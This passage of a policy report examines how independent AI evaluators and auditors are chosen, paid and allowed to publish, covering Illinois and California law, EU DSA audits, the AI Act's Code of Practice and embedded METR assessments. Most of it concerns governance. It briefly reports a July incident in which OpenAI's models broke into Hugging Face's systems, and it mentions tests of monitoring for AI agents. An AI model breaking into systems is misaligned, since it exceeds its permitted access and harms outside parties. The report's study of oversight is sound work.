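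According to Citizen Portal's account of the hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier draft of AB 1405 "premature" for much the same reason, and supporters replied that the bill did not require audits but made auditors accountable. The head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, compared registered AI auditors to the accountants whose work lets businesses trust each other's financial statements.

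The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights answers the objection in Illinois by arguing that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the demand created by a legal requirement will encourage people to develop methods. The audit also avoids the most contested question, how to measure whether a model is safe.

This approach handles methods well but is weaker on who will do the audits. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and hardly any exist for frontier AI. Latham & Watkins expects the pool of qualified auditors to be small at first, because financial auditors may lack knowledge of AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the Act requires. The law firm suggests that developers look for candidates early and consider firms that already audit cybersecurity. That is sound advice for developers,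 but it also means that the companies under audit will have much influence over which firms enter the profession.

The timetable makes this worse. Illinois's audit requirement begins on the day California's criteria for IVOs are due, and a year before California's register becomes compulsory. European regulators made a similar mistake with medical devices. Illinois can still limit the damage. The NYU centre suggests that the state's emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. That guidance could adopt California's ban on auditing one's own work and recommend California-designated auditors once there are any.

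## The European Union: independence rules for platform audits and general-purpose AI

California's rules for AI auditors take effect in 2029, but the European Union already has comparable rules for auditors of large technology companies. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The first reports, which came out in late 2024, give some idea of what to expect when a technology company chooses its own auditor.

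### Who may audit a platform

The audit duty is in Article 37 of the Act, whose wording appears in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. It sets three specific limits:

- The auditor may not have sold the platform non-audit services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards.
- It may not have audited the platform under the Act for more than ten consecutive years.
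- Its fee may not depend on the result.

The detailed rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). Forbidden services include advice on software, staff training, content moderation and private checks of whether the platform complies with the Act. Financial audits are allowed, so the firm that audits a platform's accounts may also audit its compliance. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) asks whether such a firm would hesitate to criticise Meta or Google. EY, for example, audits the accounts of both Meta and Google's parent company, and it also audited Facebook, Instagram and YouTube under the DSA. When one firm does both audits, *V* in the earlier inequality includes the fee for the financial audit. The DSA does not limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one platform.

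The platform must check that its auditor meets the conditions. It must give the auditor access to its data, computer systems, premises and staff, and may not influence the auditor's methods or conclusions. The two sides must also attach their contract to the audit report. AI evaluators and developers should have to do the same.

### Many negative opinions, few hard questions

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). The exceptions were X, which hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia, which hired Holistic AI (Tech Policy Press, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*).

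A single failed duty makes an auditor's overall opinion negative, so a high rate of negative opinions does not by itself show that the audits are strict. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that every service except Wikipedia failed at least one duty in the first round. In the second round, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion. If an auditor checks 80 duties and has an independent 3 percent chance of finding each one broken, the platform has a 91 percent chance of a negative opinion. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) reports that platforms most often failed a procedural duty in the second round, Article 16(5), which requires them to tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision.

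Auditors were much more lenient on the most important duties, in Articles 34 and 35. These require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, children or mental health. Albert found that X was the only company to receive a negative conclusion on these duties in the first round. Most auditors checked whether a platform had documented a process and linked each risk to a countermeasure, but did not form their own view of the risks.

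*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that EY agreed with Meta not to interpret the law when it audited Facebook. EY's tests therefore mostly repeated the wording of the Digital Services Act, supplemented by Meta's own definitions. For example, the Act tells platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post plainly illegal content, and Meta's threshold begins at seven violations in a year. Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also declined to give any assurance about the design, operation or monitoring of algorithms, even though the companies they audited rely on algorithms to choose what people see.

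The problem stems partly from the Commission's rules, which direct auditors to base their criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. Illinois has a similar problem with audits that measure developers against their own frameworks. Auditors also had no settled standards to apply. Chapman's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (2025) argues that an audit's effectiveness therefore depends on which firm does it. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors of eight platforms examined the labelling of influencers' paid posts. All eight platforms passed, although their auditors interpreted the duty differently and checked compliance with varying rigour.

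Payment by the client and the lack of standards could each produce the same bland report, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to this caution. FTI's audit of X shows, at least, that an auditor could have gone further.

### X replaces its auditor

In December 2023 the Commission began investigating whether X had broken the Act, including its duties on systemic risk, and it soon opened investigations into other platforms. An industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO advised auditors that they should often withhold a conclusion on any duty the Commission was investigating, because the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. In its audit of Facebook, EY withheld its conclusion on 14 provisions for this reason.

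Holznagel finds no basis in the Act for these gaps. The auditors' argument is weak, because almost any auditor might turn out to have missed something, and EY itself said that Facebook had cooperated fully. Albert suspects that auditors feared legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

FTI ignored the advice and gave X negative conclusions on parts of Articles 34 and 35. It found, among other things, that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithms and advertising affected systemic risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law. For the second round, X hired BDO, which withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating. Of the 19 companies and services in the first round, only X and the online marketplace AliExpress changed auditors.

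One change of auditor does not prove a motive, and BDO may have offered a better price. But the effect was the same as successful opinion shopping, because X went from a critical opinion to no opinion at all. The ten-year limit on an auditor's tenure did not help, because it does not protect an auditor from being dismissed after a year. The Commission's rules require a new auditor to consider earlier audits when it plans its work. Unlike the transfer rules for ships, they do not require it to report whether the platform has fixed each earlier failure.

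Some platforms keep an auditor that has criticized them. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how FTI found in the 2026 round, for the second year running, that Pornhub had failed to protect minors. Pornhub still refused to introduce age checks across its site. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act, but an audit finding does not trigger a fine by itself.

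Better testing would make it harder for auditors to rely on a platform's paperwork. In *Doing Audits Right?*, Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) propose that auditors draw samples of content and judge for themselves whether the platform handled it properly. A second auditor could then recheck the sample, much as engineering colleges rechecked pollution readings in Gujarat.

### ChatGPT's first audit

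These audits will soon apply to an AI developer. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which gives OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the extra duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Under the audit rules, OpenAI's first report should be complete by about the end of 2027.

The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) suggests that OpenAI may also have to assess the ordinary chat function, as a system related to search, but the Commission has not settled this. Even an audit that included chat would examine the service and its effects on users. Tests of whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon fall more naturally under the AI Act.

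### Appendix 3.5, clause by clause

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate such a model, including through adversarial testing, but does not require outside evaluators. The requirement to involve them comes from Appendix 3.5 of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. In a statement published with the chapter, the independent experts who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

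The central clause requires a developer to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test its model, in addition to its own tests. This requirement applies separately to each systemic risk, so a developer that has hired biologists may still need someone to test for cyberattack risks. The Code names four risks that every developer must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model.

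"Independent" means that the evaluator does not depend on the developer or its affiliates financially, operationally or for management, and that the developer does not control the evaluator's conclusions. As with California's similar wording for IVOs, the effect depends largely on how strictly the regulator interprets the definition. An evaluator that earns 40 percent of its revenue from one developer looks financially dependent, but the Code sets no threshold. The Code also lacks the DSA's specific limits on advisory work, length of service and fees that depend on the result.

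An "adequately qualified" evaluator must have expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security, and must agree to protect confidential information. No authority accredits evaluators against these criteria. The developer decides who meets them but must explain its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

The developer must also give evaluators adequate access, information and time. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), adequate access can include a model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code treats 20 business days as enough for most tests. It forbids the developer to store or analyse the evaluator's test inputs and outputs without permission. This makes it harder for the developer to watch a test and patch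 only what the evaluator tries.

Under one of two exemptions, a developer needs no outside evaluator for a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already met the Code's conditions. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and the developer must know of no difference between the two that would raise the risk.

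The second exemption applies if the developer searched early and still failed to appoint anyone suitable. The Code's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. This requirement is sensible, but the Code does not specify how much more cautious the developer has to be.

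While the Code was being drafted, the think tank interface proposed that outside assessment should be the default, with an exemption only after a four-week search for a suitable assessor, and that the AI Office should accredit assessors. The final Code included a similar default and exemption but left out accreditation. With its own list of accredited assessors, the AI Office could have more easily checked a developer's claim that nobody was suitable.

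### What a signature means

Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies can rely on it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, but according to the Code itself, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Act reserves the formal "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company complies, for official European standards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, slightly overstates the benefit when it says that following the Code gives companies this presumption.

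A company that refuses to sign the Code must still meet Article 55 and show the Commission another adequate way to comply. It could argue that thorough internal testing is enough. When the Code opened for signature in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

The Commission fines companies for breaking the Act, not the Code. To fine a signatory that skipped its outside evaluations without a valid exemption, the Commission would have to show that the company had therefore failed to evaluate its model as Article 55 requires. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

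### The Commission's own evaluators

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission avoid the client-pays arrangement by having its AI Office evaluate a model itself. The AI Office may do this if the developer's documents do not provide enough information to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. It must first consult the board of national representatives that advises on the Act. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can fine a developer that refuses.

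The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. They must have relevant expertise, be able to work objectively, and be independent of *every* provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. This requirement is much stricter than the Code's, which covers independence only from the developer under evaluation. It could exclude a consultancy that sells its own AI products, or an evaluator that depends on another developer's fees. Members of the scientific panel must also publicly declare their interests.

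The developer does not hire these experts and cannot dismiss them, so *p* in the inequality is close to zero, though some may still hope to work for the developer later. The Act requires the Commission to adopt implementing rules on how evaluations work and how it selects experts, and the value of the independence test will depend on these details. For example, a strict reading could disqualify a professor whose laboratory receives a grant from any AI company, and many of the people who know frontier models best have such ties.

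The Commission has been able to use Article 92 only since August 2026, so there is little experience to judge it by. As with the British reviews by "skilled persons", a regulator must first decide that a company deserves a closer look. In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with assessing risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Such contractors would answer to the regulator from the start.

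### Stricter rules for lesser dangers

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that identifies people by their faces or controls medical devices. Some of these systems need a certificate from a private certifier called a notified body. Article 31 requires the certifier to be independent of the system's provider, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. Its managers and assessors may not take part in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI systems. It may not sell consultancy that conflicts with its independence, and it must normally carry liability insurance. National authorities examine certifiers before they start work and can withdraw their status.

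| Examiner | Who chooses it | Rule on other work |
|---|---|---|
| Platform auditor (DSA, Article 37) | The platform | No related non-audit services for 12 months before and after |
| Outside evaluator (Code, Appendix 3.5) | The developer | General test of dependence only |
| Commission's expert (AI Act, Article 92) | The Commission | Must be independent of every AI provider |
| Certifier of high-risk systems (AI Act, Article 31) | Usually the system's provider | No design or marketing of such systems, and no conflicting consultancy |

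A certifier of face-recognition software thus faces tighter rules than an evaluator who tests whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon. The difference reflects legal history more than danger, since European product law has used notified bodies for decades and the AI Act adopted much of that system. Article 31 also has limited reach, because providers of most high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and education may assess their own products.

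Copying Article 31 into the Code would cause at least one difficulty. The article requires a certifier to be independent of the provider's competitors, but an AI evaluator funded by developers' fees will usually have several competing developers as clients. The ban on consultancy would be easier to copy.

### A developer that found nobody

Suppose a developer has signed the Code. On 1 October 2026 it notifies the Commission that a model it is training will pass the threshold for systemic risk. It plans to release the model on 1 March 2027. On 18 January it publishes a call for outside evaluators, which closes 20 business days later, on 12 February. The call offers ten business days of access and a contract that lets the developer block publication.

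Two cybersecurity evaluators reply. One rejects the contract, and the other asks for four weeks. The developer appoints neither and claims the exemption for developers that search for an evaluator and fail to find one. For biological weapons, it claims that the model is as safe as its predecessor.

The developer has to justify both claims in its Model Report, a document that it owes the AI Office before release. The search lasted exactly as long as the one in the Code's example, so the AI Office would have to look beyond its length. It could check four things:

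1. *When the search began.* The developer knew in October that it would need evaluators. A call published on the day it notified the Commission would have closed on 28 October, four months before the release. A search that starts in January is hard to describe as early.
2. *What the developer offered.* Ten business days is half the time that the Code considers enough for most tests. If nobody accepts bad terms, that does not show that nobody suitable exists.
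3. *Why it turned the applicants down.* The AI Office can demand the applications and correspondence under Article 91, which covers requests for documents. It could also ask the two evaluators for their side of the story. The one that wanted four weeks seems to have been both qualified and willing.
4. *What the developer did about the uncertainty.* If it released the model with the same safeguards and the same risk limits as it would have used after a clean outside test, it probably ignored this condition.

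The biology claim needs a different check, in which the AI Office compares the new model with the last one that an outsider tested, and not just with its immediate predecessor. Suppose the last outside test took place three models ago, and the score on a test of dangerous knowledge has risen by one point with each release. The developer may have dismissed each rise as a negligible error, but the new model scores three points higher than the one the outsider tested.

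The cybersecurity exemption looks invalid, but the AI Office might not establish this before 1 March. The Code does not require the AI Office's approval before release, and a developer acting in good faith may send a short interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days after release. Once the model is on the market, the AI Office could press the developer to hire the second evaluator, or appoint its own experts under Article 92. If those experts' evaluation raised serious and substantiated concerns, the Commission could order the developer to reduce the risk, and as a last resort it can restrict or withdraw a model.

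If the AI Office used Article 92 whenever a developer made a doubtful claim of this kind, developers would gain much less from a half-hearted search, because an outside evaluator they did not choose would assess them anyway. These evaluations would take a lot of staff time. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, and to recruit them faster and pay them better than EU rules normally allow.

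## Evaluators inside AI companies: who controls publication

A developer can let an evaluator reach an honest conclusion and still keep that conclusion from the public. Illinois will make developers publish a redacted copy of their yearly audits, but for most other AI evaluations, the developer and evaluator agree in a private contract on what can be published. The contract matters most in embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, because they learn far more than someone who tests a model over the internet, and much of it is confidential.

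### What a contract can allow

An unfavourable finding may have to get past several terms:

- Confidentiality: the evaluator promises not to reveal what it learns. Without an exception for findings, it may have little left to publish.
- Review: the developer reads a draft and points out errors, but the evaluator decides what to change.
- Redaction: the developer can cut certain kinds of information.
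- Approval: nothing appears unless the developer agrees, which amounts to a veto.
- Exit: the developer can withdraw and block the findings. In the version that Charnock and colleagues describe, the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the assessment.
- Termination: the developer can end access early, leaving the evaluator with half the evidence.
- Legal action: the developer can sue an evaluator that it accuses of breaking any of these terms.

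A right to redact differs from a veto only if the contract limits what the developer may cut. Suppose an evaluator plants 100 forbidden actions in a developer's internal traffic and the monitoring system misses 40. If the contract lets the developer redact only security details, the developer can remove the explanation of how the 40 got through, but the public still learns the number. The developer can remove the number too if the contract covers any non-public information, since the number wasn't public before the report.

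The evaluator's best protection against a broad redaction right is permission to disclose that the developer used it, though readers may learn little from that disclosure. Redactions are harder to interpret than blocked reports. Suppose a quarter of assessments find something serious, and developers use an exit clause to block 60 percent of those reports but only 5 percent of the others. A reader who knows that an assessment took place but finds no report can infer an 80 percent chance that it found something serious. But if developers cut key evidence from 80 percent of all reports, whatever the findings, because it overlaps with trade secrets, gaps in a particular report don't help the reader judge whether the evaluator found something serious.

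### Why developers want to see the report first

Developers have good reasons to read a report before the public does. A report that describes a weakness in a company's monitoring could help an attacker exploit that weakness, and one that describes a biology test could reveal which dangerous questions a model answers well. Anthropic says it cannot share everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

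Embedded evaluators also overhear conversations, and employees may tell them about matters outside the assessment. If an evaluator later works for a rival, the first developer could lose an advantage that cost it a great deal of money. Leaked research methods could also speed up the rival's work, which should worry people who want AI development to slow down.

Attackers can target evaluators themselves. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, others tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both attacks as near misses and spent more on security. It already had strict rules, according to its *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026): it sorts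 information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved may discuss an unreleased model, using codenames.

Working on the developer's premises reduces some of these risks, because evaluators can use company laptops and leave their notes behind. Charnock and colleagues also suggest a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. They argue that with strict enough rules, evaluators could be less likely to take secrets with them than the developer's own employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

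These reasons justify cutting particular facts and sometimes delaying a conclusion, but not letting the developer suppress the conclusion permanently. If a report's main finding is that a safeguard does not work, for example, it makes sense to give the developer a fixed period to repair it before publication.

### Three assessments in 2026

METR, which relies on donations, took part in all three of the assessments below.

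| | Anthropic, March | OpenAI, July and August | Anthropic, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One METR employee | A small team from METR and Redwood Research | METR staff equal to about 2.5 full-time people |
| Duration | Three weeks | Six days on site | Eleven weeks |
| Access | Part of the system that monitors internal AI agents | Transcripts and staff, but no queries to the model involved and no direct view of relevant infrastructure data | Internal data, about 15 interviews and a private risk report |
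| Payment | METR takes no fees from AI companies | METR takes no fees from AI companies | None, apart from free use of models |
| Control of publication | METR wrote the report, with sensitive details redacted | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of scope and terms | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

In the March assessment, METR found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and security. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic fixed one of them in less than 24 hours. They also point out that METR's public report describes no formal procedure for escalating a concern if Anthropic refused to act.

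METR reused the March findings in a wider report on risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR was allowed to include in the public version, but they had no editorial control over that version. Charnock and colleagues note that the public report leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission, so a reader cannot always tell where evidence is missing.

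The OpenAI assessment covered the July incident in which the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI could not redact the agreed description of the assignment, so readers would at least know what the evaluators had set out to do. The published report also explained what access the evaluators had lacked and how much the redactions mattered.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for the third assessment, roughly nine times as many working weeks as in March. They studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it.

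METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the cuts to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

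Anthropic does not seem to have used its redaction right to hide bad news. In a second report published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models in use in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a related disagreement. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was not yet speeding up the company's research by a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public learned of this difference between the versions only because an outsider had read both and could write about them.

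The redactions still have a drawback. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might therefore reach a different answer from the same evidence. Cotra (2026) makes a broader version of this argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, and worries that talk of "auditing" is premature. If evaluators have to rely on judgement, other researchers need to see the evidence to challenge that judgement and develop better methods.

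### The dispute over terms

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Under his proposal, the developer could redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not redact a finding for being unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" is the loosest of these terms, because almost any serious finding about a product could affect its sales.

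OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators employee-like access too, and the company said they should have "editorial independence". Within days, outside experts wrote a letter, backed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, setting conditions for embedding evaluators at the two companies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

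Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks. One of them said the two sides were discussing having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A third person, with knowledge of past dealings, said that an evaluator may need information the company regards as a trade secret to judge a risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

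Two proposed restrictions would protect secrets: having a colleague watch when employees talk to an evaluator, and limiting each evaluator to one developer. But employees may speak less openly when a colleague is watching, and an evaluator limited to one developer would depend more on that developer and could not compare its practices with a rival's.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story, adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators and that OpenAI defended cuts to protect confidential information. Some caution about an untested partner is understandable, but approval rights over newcomers' reports put the heaviest control on the evaluators least able to refuse bad terms, because they don't yet have a reputation.

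Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, a Japanese news report, that the team has six people. They have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. METR's heavily redacted report came out three weeks later. That assessment had started about a month before Amodei's September promise, so its terms may not show how Anthropic will treat the new team.

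On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presents the arrangement as meeting the White House accord, which sets a lower standard than Altman's promise.

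### Conditions set by evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent evaluators, published a standard called AEF-1 in 2025. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, an independent evaluation needs four things:

- technical access, which means at least the freedom to put any question to the model and ideally a view of its internal workings
- enough computing power to try things out and repeat tests
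- enough time for a thorough assessment
- control by the evaluator over scope, methods and the presentation of results

Under the standard, evaluators should also be open about their methods. The OpenAI investigation fell short of the standard on access because the evaluators could not query the model involved. This gap does not make the findings wrong, but a reader who knew the standard would notice it immediately.

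In 2026 the forum added minimum conditions for embedded work. Charnock and colleagues draw on them in recommending that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties to the developer and any payment that depends on the findings. AEF-1 is voluntary. Its main value may be that evaluators can cite it in negotiations instead of each arguing for the same terms alone.

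Charnock and colleagues go further in their own recommendations, published in September 2026. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least quarterly, covering their evidence, the limits of their work and any recommendations the developer had not yet carried out. Before publication, the developer could correct errors and redact narrowly defined categories of sensitive information, and the evaluator would state whether any redaction mattered to its conclusions. The developer would then publish a response saying which recommendations it accepted, when it would act on them and why it rejected the rest.

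Serious findings would go to a named senior employee responsible for safety. Any that this person did not resolve would go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is useful because a quarterly report is slow for a developer that releases a model every two months. But everyone who receives the findings this way has duties to the company, and the evaluator cannot make any of them act.

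### A drug company gives up its veto

In a well-documented case from medicine, a sponsor blocked publication of a study and later gave way. In the late 1980s the maker of Synthroid, the leading thyroid drug in the United States, paid Betty Dong and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with cheaper versions. The contract barred them from publishing without the company's written consent. They found that the drugs were equivalent. The medical journal JAMA was about to print the article in January 1995 when the company, by then owned by Boots, threatened legal action. The university would not defend the researchers, and Dong withdrew the article.

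The Wall Street Journal exposed the dispute in 1996. Under pressure from the press and the federal drug regulator, Synthroid's new owner, Knoll, dropped its objection, and JAMA published the study in April 1997. The study estimated that switching to the cheaper versions could save Americans $356 million a year. Patients and insurers sued, and Knoll paid more than $100 million to settle.

The study gave buyers new information, but 27 months late. In that time, an AI developer that releases a model every two months would have released about 13 more models. Dong's data stayed valid during the delay because the drugs did not change, but a report on an AI company's monitoring could be out of date within weeks.

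In 2001 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would refuse studies whose sponsors could block publication. When Michelle Mello and colleagues surveyed American medical schools a few years later, more than 85 percent of the research administrators who replied said they would not accept a contract that let a sponsor decide whether results were published. The survey does not show how much the editors' policy contributed to this. But the editors had leverage, because drug companies want their trials in good journals. AI developers do not need a journal to sell a model, so similar pressure would have to come from the evaluators themselves, by refusing as a group to sign contracts that let a developer block publication.

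### Contract, safe harbour, statute or regulator

A contract is the quickest protection to get, and METR's right to disclose redactions shows that it can be useful. The right to publish should survive if the developer ends the engagement early, and the evaluator needs access to its own notes until the report is out. Even a perfect contract would not stop the developer from choosing another evaluator next time, so *p* and *V* in the inequality from the first section stay the same. If the developer breaks the contract, the evaluator also has to decide whether to sue a company whose models it hopes to keep testing.

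A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue people for good-faith research within agreed limits. The American cybersecurity agency CISA already recommends such promises to organisations that invite outsiders to report security flaws. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed one for AI researchers, along with a promise not to suspend their accounts. These protections matter most to outsiders who test public models without an invitation, since they risk both lawsuits and losing access. Embedded evaluators already have permission to test, so they need the safe harbour to cover their reports too. The promise binds only the developer, so a customer could still sue an evaluator who came across its confidential data.

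If evaluators had a statutory right to publish, they would not have to bargain for it. The law could void any contract term that stops an evaluator from publishing its conclusions, which would give a new evaluator the same protection as METR. It would still have to let developers redact real secrets. A small panel with suitable security clearance could settle disputes over redactions by reading the full and redacted versions and deciding within, say, ten working days. The main risk is that developers would stop inviting evaluators, so the right would work best alongside a law that requires outside assessments.

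A duty to report serious findings to a regulator suits evidence that is too dangerous to publish, because the regulator could read a largely unredacted report without revealing anything to competitors or attackers. A duty also protects the evaluator somewhat better than a right does, because a developer has less reason to resent a report required by law. Developers could still prefer evaluators who rarely find anything to report. Charnock and colleagues expect government reporting to be difficult while assessments are voluntary, and want individual evaluators to keep any existing whistleblowing rights in the meantime.

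The regulator must also be willing to act. Gujarat's pollution board received audit reports for years and hardly used them. The US federal AI testing centre's response to a finding might depend on which developers the White House favoured, given the informal reporting that PBS News described. Requiring evaluators to send the same report to a second authority, such as a state attorney general, would make it harder for one administration to suppress the report.

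## Few evaluators and few developers: can the mechanisms work?

Most of the mechanisms depend on a regulator being able to replace one evaluator with another. A lottery needs several candidates, rotation needs a successor, and the threat of losing a licence is credible only if another evaluator can take over the work. Frontier AI has so few developers and qualified evaluators that any one of them is hard to replace.

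### The size of the market

There is no official list of organisations that can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. METR is among the best documented. Its website lists 25 technical and 7 operations staff, in addition to its leaders and policy staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a hostile essay, puts the total at about 35. METR's money comes mainly from donations, including about $17 million that it announced in 2024 from the Audacious Project, TED's funding initiative. It also earns a little from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

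METR has placed six people inside Anthropic, about a quarter of METR's technical staff if all six come from it. Two teams of that size at each of six developers would need 72 people, nearly three times METR's technical staff. A small organisation can evaluate more developers if its staff don't stay at each one, as in the four-company risk assessment that METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes.

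Some governments have larger teams. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute advertised more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. But Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led the network's joint tests also ran the models, while Kenya's institute translated data and wrote tasks, with no record of running a model. Probably fewer than ten members can do a full evaluation alone. Public and private evaluators are also financially linked, since the British institute helps fund METR.

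As for developers, the experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code expected it to apply to 5 to 15 companies. Illinois has not published a list of the developers its law covers. The six companies that signed the White House accord are a reasonable guess, although Nvidia, one of the six, mainly makes chips and may not have trained a model large enough for the law to apply.

The number of audits needed depends on what the law requires. Six developers would need six a year under an annual requirement like Illinois's, and 12 under the federal FRONTIER AI Act, which Kalkar and colleagues describe as requiring an assessment every six months. If the law required an evaluator to test every new model, and each developer released one every two months, evaluators would have to do 36 tests a year.

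### Five evaluators for six developers

Suppose five evaluators, A to E, are qualified to assess six developers, numbered 1 to 6. That makes 30 possible pairings, but conflicts of interest rule out eight:

- A designed developer 1's biology test.
- B sold monitoring tools to developers 1 and 2.
- C helps to sell the products of developers 1 and 3.
- D's owners hold shares in developers 2 and 4.
- E's director is married to a board member of developer 5.

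The law requires two evaluators for each developer, and both must leave when their term ends. The outgoing pairs are D and E at developer 1, A and C at 2, B and E at 3, A and B at 4, C and D at 5, and A and C at 6. The table shows how many evaluators each developer could use next.

| Eligible evaluators | Dev. 1 | Dev. 2 | Dev. 3 | Dev. 4 | Dev. 5 | Dev. 6 | Developers with at least two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
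| After removing conflicts | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| After both outgoing evaluators leave | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
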